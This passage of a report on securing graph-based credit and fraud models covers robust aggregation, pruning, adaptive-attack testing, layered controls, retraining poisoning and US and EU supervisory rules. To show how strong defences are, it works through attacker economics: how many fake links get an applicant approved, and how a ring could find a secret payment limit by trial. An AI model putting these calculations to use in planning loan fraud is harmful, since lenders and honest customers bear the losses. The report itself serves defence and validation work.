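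These results are encouraging for lenders that build graphs from similarity, but they provide little evidence about graphs of payments or guarantees, where an attacker can add a link without changing any feature. Both attack methods also need a mask to keep them from altering features that an applicant can't easily change, such as age.

### Limiting the influence of neighbours

A lender can change how the model combines neighbours' values instead of training it to resist bad links. In the worked score, the applicant's neighbours had values of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and two new links at 0.90 raised their mean to 0.54. If the model used the median, the same two links would raise the median only to 0.40. The score would be 0.35 and the lender would refuse the applicant. A third link at 0.90 would raise the median to 0.65 and the score to 0.475, so the applicant would need three links instead of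 two to be approved.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, found the same weakness in real models on two citation graphs. They tested existing defences against attacks designed for each model. Only three defences clearly outperformed a plain GCN, and all three limit the influence of outlying neighbours in ways related to the median. Once the attacker changed enough links, even these three were less accurate than a model that ignored links.

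Their own design reduces the influence of very different neighbours further. It penalises a difference of $y$ between two linked nodes by

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

The model lowers the total penalty by pulling linked nodes towards each other. The penalty stops growing once two linked nodes differ by more than the threshold $\gamma$, so they no longer pull on each other. The effect is similar to pruning, which removes links that look suspicious.

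Suppose the lender in the worked score uses the mean but ignores any neighbour whose value differs from the applicant's by 0.30 or more. Links to customers at 0.90 then have no effect on the score. But an applicant who knows the rule can get approved by adding seven links to customers at 0.59, just inside the limit. If the rule stays secret, it may stop the attack completely. If it becomes known, an applicant still needs seven links instead of two, and that is the only part of the protection that doesn't depend on secrecy.

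Pruning can also fail because of the data it relies on. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) describes a detector that learns what is normal from accounts presumed to be honest. On XBlock, a blockchain dataset, it caught 80.5% of the accounts that used misleading links to hide, but only 39.0% when 10% of the accounts it learned from were fraudulent. Contamination at XBlock's natural rate of 0.8% did no harm, and on Reddit data detection did not clearly decline as contamination rose.

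### Attackers who know the defence

For years, researchers mostly tested graph defences against attackers who knew nothing about them. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) showed that such tests were misleading. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for seven of the most popular defences, and most of the defences did no better, or only slightly better, than a GNN with no defence.

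A test that adapts to the defence in this way starts from how the defence works. If the model prunes links between dissimilar accounts, the tester looks for harmful links between similar ones. If a detector screens applications before the model scores them, the attack has to get past both. According to *GPromptShield* (2026), the graphs from these attacks can also be reused as a first check on new defences, and they provide about 2,700 test cases based on two citation graphs. A new defence that fails on them is weak, but one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

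*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, reports over 453,000 experiments on six graphs, none of them financial. On the Cora citation graph, the strongest attack that changed one link made a plain GCN misclassify 32.1% of its targets. With GNNGuard, a defence that weakens or prunes suspicious links, the same attack succeeded on 8.1%. But Ngo, Alom and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed to get around each defence, the kind that had defeated many earlier defences.

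GNNGuard got its best result on Chameleon, a heterophilic graph, where no attack changed any decision because GNNGuard had pruned every link. A fraud model that did this would be safe from attacks on links only because it had stopped using them. Testers should therefore compare any defended GNN with a model that doesn't use the graph. If the GNN does no better on ordinary cases, the lender could use the other model instead.

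In the same comparison, the model by Hou and colleagues cut one attack's success rate on Squirrel, another heterophilic graph, from 62.4% to 1.9%, but the rate was 20.5% when the attacker changed the links before training. A lender that retrains on recent data needs to test against link changes made both before and after training.

Ngo and colleagues also found that well-connected nodes were much harder to attack, even without a defence. Averaging explains much of this, because each neighbour counts for less when there are more of them. The applicant in the worked score would need fifteen links at 0.90 instead of two if they had thirty neighbours instead of three, with the same mean. A test that averages over all customers can therefore hide a serious weakness among those with few links.

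Adversarial training has also produced misleading results. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler et al., 2023) traced most of the benefit in an earlier study to a flaw in the test. The model was trained on a graph that included the test nodes and their original links, so it could resist an attack by repeating its predictions from before the attack. A lender can avoid this flaw by testing on customers who joined after the training data ended.

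Many earlier attacks were also unrealistic because they limited only the total number of changes. On one citation graph, an attacker allowed to change 5% of the links could make all 798 changes to a few papers, although the average paper had fewer than six links. Gosch and colleagues added a limit on the changes to each node. They found that adversarial training worked as well as the best other defences when they used this limit, chose more flexible GNNs and kept test nodes out of the training data.

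More recent work has started to test defences against attackers who know how they work. *RGDM* (2026) reports that its defence still helped in this case, but warns that the result doesn't certify the model against every white-box attack. Certification would require a mathematical proof that no permitted change could alter a decision. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes such guarantees as sought-after but still limited.

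### Making features and links costly to fake

The FraudBench results on IEEE-CIS are the best evidence here that it helps to rely on information attackers can't control. With projection alone, the attack reduced the model's PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.079. When the mask froze the fields that the researchers thought a fraudster couldn't change, PR-AUC fell only to 0.412. The Lending Club model gained nothing from its mask, because the attack was just as effective when it changed only the fields borrowers controlled.

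A mask is only an assumption about which fields an attacker can change. A fraudster can't edit a payment firm's internal risk score, but may be able to improve it by behaving like a good customer for a few months. *Grad* describes fraudsters on a real payment service who imitated honest users' features so closely that only faint signs of fraud remained. For each field, a lender should therefore ask how much money, effort or time a fraudster would need to change the value, directly or indirectly.

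The same reasoning applies to links. Adding a contact in an app is free, while making regular payments to an established customer for a year takes time and money. For example, a fraudster might expect to make $2,000 from a loan and have to spend $400 on each convincing link. If two links are enough, the attack costs $800 and is profitable. If a pruning rule raises the number needed to seven, it costs $2,800 and loses money. If each link cost only $50, seven would cost $350, and the attack would still be profitable.

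Links that are hard to create offer little protection against someone who takes over a mule account, and relying on them can count against honest people who have recently moved to a country or opened their first account. A lender that trusted only long-standing links would lose much of the graph's value for new customers, the group for which Ant's graph model outperformed its conventional one.

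## Adding checks outside the model and meeting supervisory rules

A fraudster who gets a good score from the model still has to pass as a real customer, collect the money and move it before anyone objects. Firms put checks at each of these steps. Most of these checks work equally well against someone who knows the model's design, so they are especially useful to a firm that expects the design to leak.

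### Checks before and after the score

The table lists the usual controls, the step in an attack that each one obstructs, and what it leaves open.

| Control | Step it blocks or makes dearer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Opening accounts in stolen or invented names | Mules who use their own names |
| Device checks | Running many accounts from a few phones | Rings that can afford more phones |
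| Income and bank-data checks | Claiming a false income or hiding debts | Real accounts with misleading payments |
| Shared fraud databases | Reusing a known identity at another firm | Identities that no firm has caught yet |
| Low starting limits | Taking a large sum from a new account | Fraudsters who patiently repay their first loans |
| Payment delays | Moving the money before anyone checks | Fraud that nobody notices during the delay |
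| Manual review | Getting a doubtful case accepted | Cases that the model confidently accepts |
| Monitoring of linked accounts | Keeping the other accounts after the firm catches one | Accounts with no visible connection |
| Retraining on confirmed fraud | Repeating a method that once worked | New methods, and fraud that nobody confirmed |

Income and bank-data checks also make the model harder to fool. An applicant can't easily change an income that the lender reads from a payroll record, so that field is like the ones the mask froze in FraudBench.

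Firms rarely publish how much fraud each check stops, so there is little evidence of how well the checks work. NIST cites the face-recognition service ID.me, which US states used to verify the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. That figure excludes attempts it failed to detect. People can try to fool such a service without knowing how its model works. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later got fake driving licences past ID.me by wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

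The best financial evidence on manual review is the live test by Cartella and colleagues, in which most of the altered frauds got a lower risk score but few avoided human review. The test doesn't show how many of the rest a reviewer would have caught. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied also sends doubtful pages to analysts, and NIST notes that attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images on some of them. But analysts would never have seen any altered page that the detector confidently accepted. A lender that reviews only applicants near its cut-off has the same gap.

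### What a fraud ring pays before its first loan

Suppose a ring needs 20 linked accounts, 30% of its attempts pass the identity check, and each attempt costs $50 in documents, phone numbers and somebody's time. These figures are invented. With $n$ accounts, a cost of $c$ per attempt and a pass rate of $p$, the ring should expect to spend

$$\frac{n\,c}{p} = \frac{20 \times 50}{0.30} \approx 3{,}333$$

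dollars on about 67 attempts before it applies for a single loan. Luck could easily move the total by $600 in either direction. A ring that has a complete copy of the model pays exactly the same as one that has never seen it.

The identity check also makes secrecy more valuable. Each working account costs the ring about $167, so if the ring doesn't know how many accounts it needs and opens five too many, it wastes about $833. Without the check, every attempt would succeed and the same mistake would cost $250.

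The attack's profit depends on how much each account can borrow. If the lender approves every application and starts new customers at $500, the ring collects $10,000 and makes a profit of about $6,700. With a starting limit of $150, it collects $3,000 and loses money. But few honest customers want a loan that small, so most lenders would also need a better identity check. If only 10% of the ring's attempts passed, its accounts would cost $10,000, which is everything it could borrow at $500 each. The lender would need to measure how many honest applicants the stricter check turned away.

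The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of passing. In practice, a ring whose forged document passes will use the same kind again, and its pass rate will rise. A lender that recognises the forgery can reject all the ring's later attempts and search for earlier accounts that used it.

Random checks make a large ring much riskier to run than a single account. Suppose a lender manually reviews a random 5% of new loans before paying out. A fraudster with one account has a 95% chance of avoiding review, but a ring with 20 accounts has only a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of avoiding it entirely. If reviewers recognise only half of the fraudulent loans they see, the ring's chance of escaping detection rises to about 60%. The lender could publish the 5% rate without weakening this check, provided nobody can predict which loans it will pick.

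Catching one account helps a lender much more if it also monitors links, because it can hold payments to the other 19 while it investigates. If the ring keeps its accounts apart to avoid this, it loses the links between them that it wanted in the model's input. Some accounts linked to the caught one will belong to honest people or businesses, such as a relative or a local shop, so briefly holding their payments is a fairer first response than closing their accounts.

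### Retraining without learning from the attacker

Retraining on confirmed fraud makes an old trick less useful, but it also gives attackers a way to influence the next model. Attackers have targeted other systems that learn from new data. NIST describes several large campaigns in which spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt the training of Gmail's spam filter. In another case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so that it would misclassify that family.

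A lender has one advantage over an email provider, because attackers can't simply choose a loan's label, which depends on whether the borrower repays. A fraud ring can still get good labels by repaying small loans through accounts that resemble the ones it plans to use later.

A fraud ring can corrupt the training data more easily by going undetected. Most of Weixin Pay's users had no label, and if a firm treats every account without a confirmed fraud as honest, it will train its next model on the ring's undetected accounts as examples of good customers. A firm can reduce this risk by leaving recent unconfirmed cases out of the training data or giving them less weight. It can also keep a fixed set of thoroughly investigated cases and check that each new model still catches the frauds among them. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this problem because a ring needs to change the model's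 output for only a few accounts. NIST recommends monitoring accuracy for attacks that degrade the whole model.

### What US bank supervisors ask

None of the main US and EU texts treats secrecy as a sufficient defence, though the American guidance for banks doesn't discuss attacks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the previous standard text, SR 11-7, in April 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same guidance.

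SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) but covers other AI models, so it applies to a GNN that predicts defaults. It also excludes simple rule-based software, which probably includes many hand-written fraud rules.

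Validation under the guidance has three parts. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. Banks should also have "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts who have enough standing to get the model changed. A bank that keeps its model secret from the public must therefore still show it to the people who validate it.

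A bank could follow all of this guidance and still miss a weakness that nobody has exploited yet, because outcomes analysis uses data on past borrowers and the applicants in an evasion attack behave differently from them. The guidance allows the attack tests in the previous section but doesn't call for them.

The guidance also has limited force. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance doesn't cover online lenders and payment firms that aren't banks, although the banks that work with them may pass on similar demands.

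The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the model-risk booklet in its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. It announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported a new OCC framework for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence". The framework sets no new expectations for banks.

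### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act has binding rules on attacks for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced in the legal database SpringLex, includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (people rather than companies) or set their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. A model that scores only companies is therefore outside this category, but one that also scores sole proprietors, as DefaultGNN does, may be inside it. According to *Recital 58*, credit scores affect people's access to money, housing, electricity and telephone services, and scoring systems may discriminate.

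Fraud models are harder to classify when a firm also uses them for credit. For example, one GNN using a graph of customers and payments might supply a default risk to the lending team and a fraud warning to the payments team. The law firm William Fry reads the exception as covering systems whose main intended purpose is fraud detection. On that reading, a lender can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a fraud warning to a credit model. The recital, unlike the annex, describes the exempt systems as "provided for by Union law", which could support a narrower reading. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on this part of the annex, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, and firms should check the final version before relying on the exception.

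For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack:

- poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components;
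- inputs designed to make the model err, which include evasion attacks;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- exploitation of flaws in the model.

Secrecy could help against the attacks on confidentiality, which presumably include model extraction. The article lists evasion separately, so a company would still have to explain what happens when applicants change their links, even if nobody has copied its model. The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This applies to a lender whose system keeps learning from repayments, because it sees none from the applicants it refuses.

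The article sets no fixed threshold for compliance. Measures must suit the circumstances and risks, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. It is unclear whether an applicant who pays respectable customers to improve a score is an "unauthorised third party", since anyone may apply for a loan and send money to anyone. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

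The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. A private lender's system that is already in use on 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Routine retraining of the same design probably wouldn't count, but adding a graph to a model that had none probably would. A lender could therefore run an old, easily fooled model for years without having to meet Article 15.

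### DORA and the NIST taxonomy

A fraud model that isn't covered by the AI Act's high-risk rules can still fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025. DORA requires banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies to protect their computer systems, monitor them for unusual activity, test them and report major incidents. They must protect the availability, authenticity and integrity of data as well as its confidentiality, so hiding a system's details isn't enough to comply.

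Supervisors also select certain firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, specialists imitate real attackers against live systems. The rules cover computer systems in general and don't require a firm to test its credit model. A firm could include the model, for example by asking the testers to get fictitious applicants approved. Otherwise the testers might test only passwords and servers, and the firm would learn nothing about its scores.

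NIST's taxonomy is voluntary but deals with attacks on models much more directly. It justifies assuming a white-box attacker, who has unrealistically good access and knows about the defences, as a way to find out how a system would fare in the worst case. Recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which a client allowed 1,000 calls a day could make in a day, though the evidence is mostly from fields such as image recognition.

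NIST acknowledges in its taxonomy that secrecy has some value, because attackers often copy a model to plan another attack, and preventing the copy can stop later attacks that depend on it. It lists query limits and the detection of suspicious queries as possible measures, but warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around them. Because most defences also lack mathematical guarantees, NIST suggests that organisations may need measures beyond adversarial testing, though it doesn't prescribe which ones. For a lender, the identity checks and starting limits in the example above are obvious candidates, because they limit the loss even when the model gives the wrong answer.

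### Validating a model the bank can't inspect

A vendor that hides its model's details from attackers may also hide them from validators at the banks that buy its scores. The Federal Reserve recognises that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology, but it still expects the bank to validate the product. Under its guidance, sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's design, development data and performance. The guidance doesn't explain how a bank should understand data that the vendor refuses to disclose.

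The guidance allows outside parties to carry out validation, so one solution is for a specialist to inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement and report its weaknesses to the bank. Several of the vendor's clients could share the cost. The bank would have to judge how independent the specialist was, especially if the vendor had chosen or paid them.

A contract can supply much of the rest by requiring the vendor to disclose the broad types of data and links it uses, to warn clients before it changes the model, and to report any theft of the model or its data. The bank can also ask for the results of the vendor's own attack tests. The vendor should disclose what limits those tests placed on the attacker, because a success rate means little without them. Where a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to give the financial firm rights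 of access, inspection and audit. Those rights help a bank examine the service, but auditing security procedures does not replace testing the score. From December 2027, vendors of high-risk systems will also have to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

The bank's right to run tests needs its own contract clause because validation can look like model theft. Suppose a bank has 1,000 past applicants scored five times each, changing a different field each time. The vendor sees 5,000 queries in nearly identical sets of five, a pattern that query monitoring should catch. If the vendor responded with false scores, as FICO has proposed for suspected probers, the bank would be validating scores that no real applicant receives. A separate test account with agreed limits and no deliberately false scores avoids this.

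Such tests can't cover the links if the vendor looks them up itself, but the vendor can run that part for the bank. It could take 500 applicants whom the bank refused, add links to two safe customers in a private copy of the graph, and report how many would now pass. The bank would learn how easily links can change its decisions, but it wouldn't see anyone else's data or the model's parameters.

Outcomes analysis requires nothing from the vendor beyond the scores the bank already receives. If the vendor gives 20,000 of the bank's borrowers a 2% default risk, the bank should expect about 400 defaults, and chance alone could easily move that number by 20. If a fraud ring takes out 20 loans and repays nothing, the total rises to about 420, which looks normal. But if the ring is among 400 customers who joined recently, the bank would expect eight defaults in that group and see about 28. Splitting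 the results by account age, link type and sales channel therefore reveals attacks that don't show in the overall total.

This method is slow, because loans take months to go bad. Defaults also rise together in a recession, so the normal range is wider than it would be if each loan defaulted independently. And the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A ring can avoid even the detailed comparison if many lenders buy the same score. It could take two loans from each of ten lenders, and no lender would see anything unusual. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* describes a related problem within a single bank, where several models can fail together because they depend on the same vendor. Often only the vendor can see the pattern across lenders. Clients should therefore ask the vendor to compare scores with outcomes using all clients' combined data, which requires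 each client to report its defaults and confirmed frauds.

### Why firms withhold fraud rules

Firms commonly keep their fraud rules and thresholds secret, and the case for doing so is stronger than for hiding a GNN's architecture. A fraudster who learns that a firm holds every payment above $1,000 can send $990, but would learn little about what to do next from the architecture. If the rule leaks, the firm can change the limit the same day, although a lower limit will delay more legitimate payments.

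A determined ring can find a fixed limit by trial. If it knows only that the limit is between zero and $2,000, it would need about six test payments to locate the limit to within $50. Suppose three of those payments trigger the rule and the ring loses an account each time. At $167 an account, the search costs about $500, and the ring has to repeat it whenever the limit moves. That is a modest obstacle for a ring that has already spent $3,300 on accounts.

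Someone with a single stolen account can't run such a search and may not think of trying, so publishing the limit would help that person most. Card thieves' first purchases suggest that many fraudsters don't study the detector before they act, so a secret rule can stop much careless fraud even if it barely slows an organised ring. NIST defends adversarial testing on similar grounds, arguing that a measure can be useful if it requires more effort or skill than would-be attackers have. There appears to be no public estimate of how fraud losses split between careless individuals and organised rings, so a firm has to judge this from its own confirmed cases.

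The argument for secrecy covers exact limits and combinations of warning signs, but it is weaker for facts that any customer can discover. The firm loses little by telling people that it checks devices or delays some first payments, and doing so may deter a few would-be fraudsters.

Secret rules still need independent testers inside the firm. Hand-written rules probably fall outside the US model guidance, and customers can't challenge a rule they don't know exists, so an outdated rule can block legitimate payments for years. A tester with the full list can count how many payments each rule stopped last year and how many of those turned out to be fraudulent. The tester can also measure how much fraud the remaining checks would catch if a fraud ring had the list.
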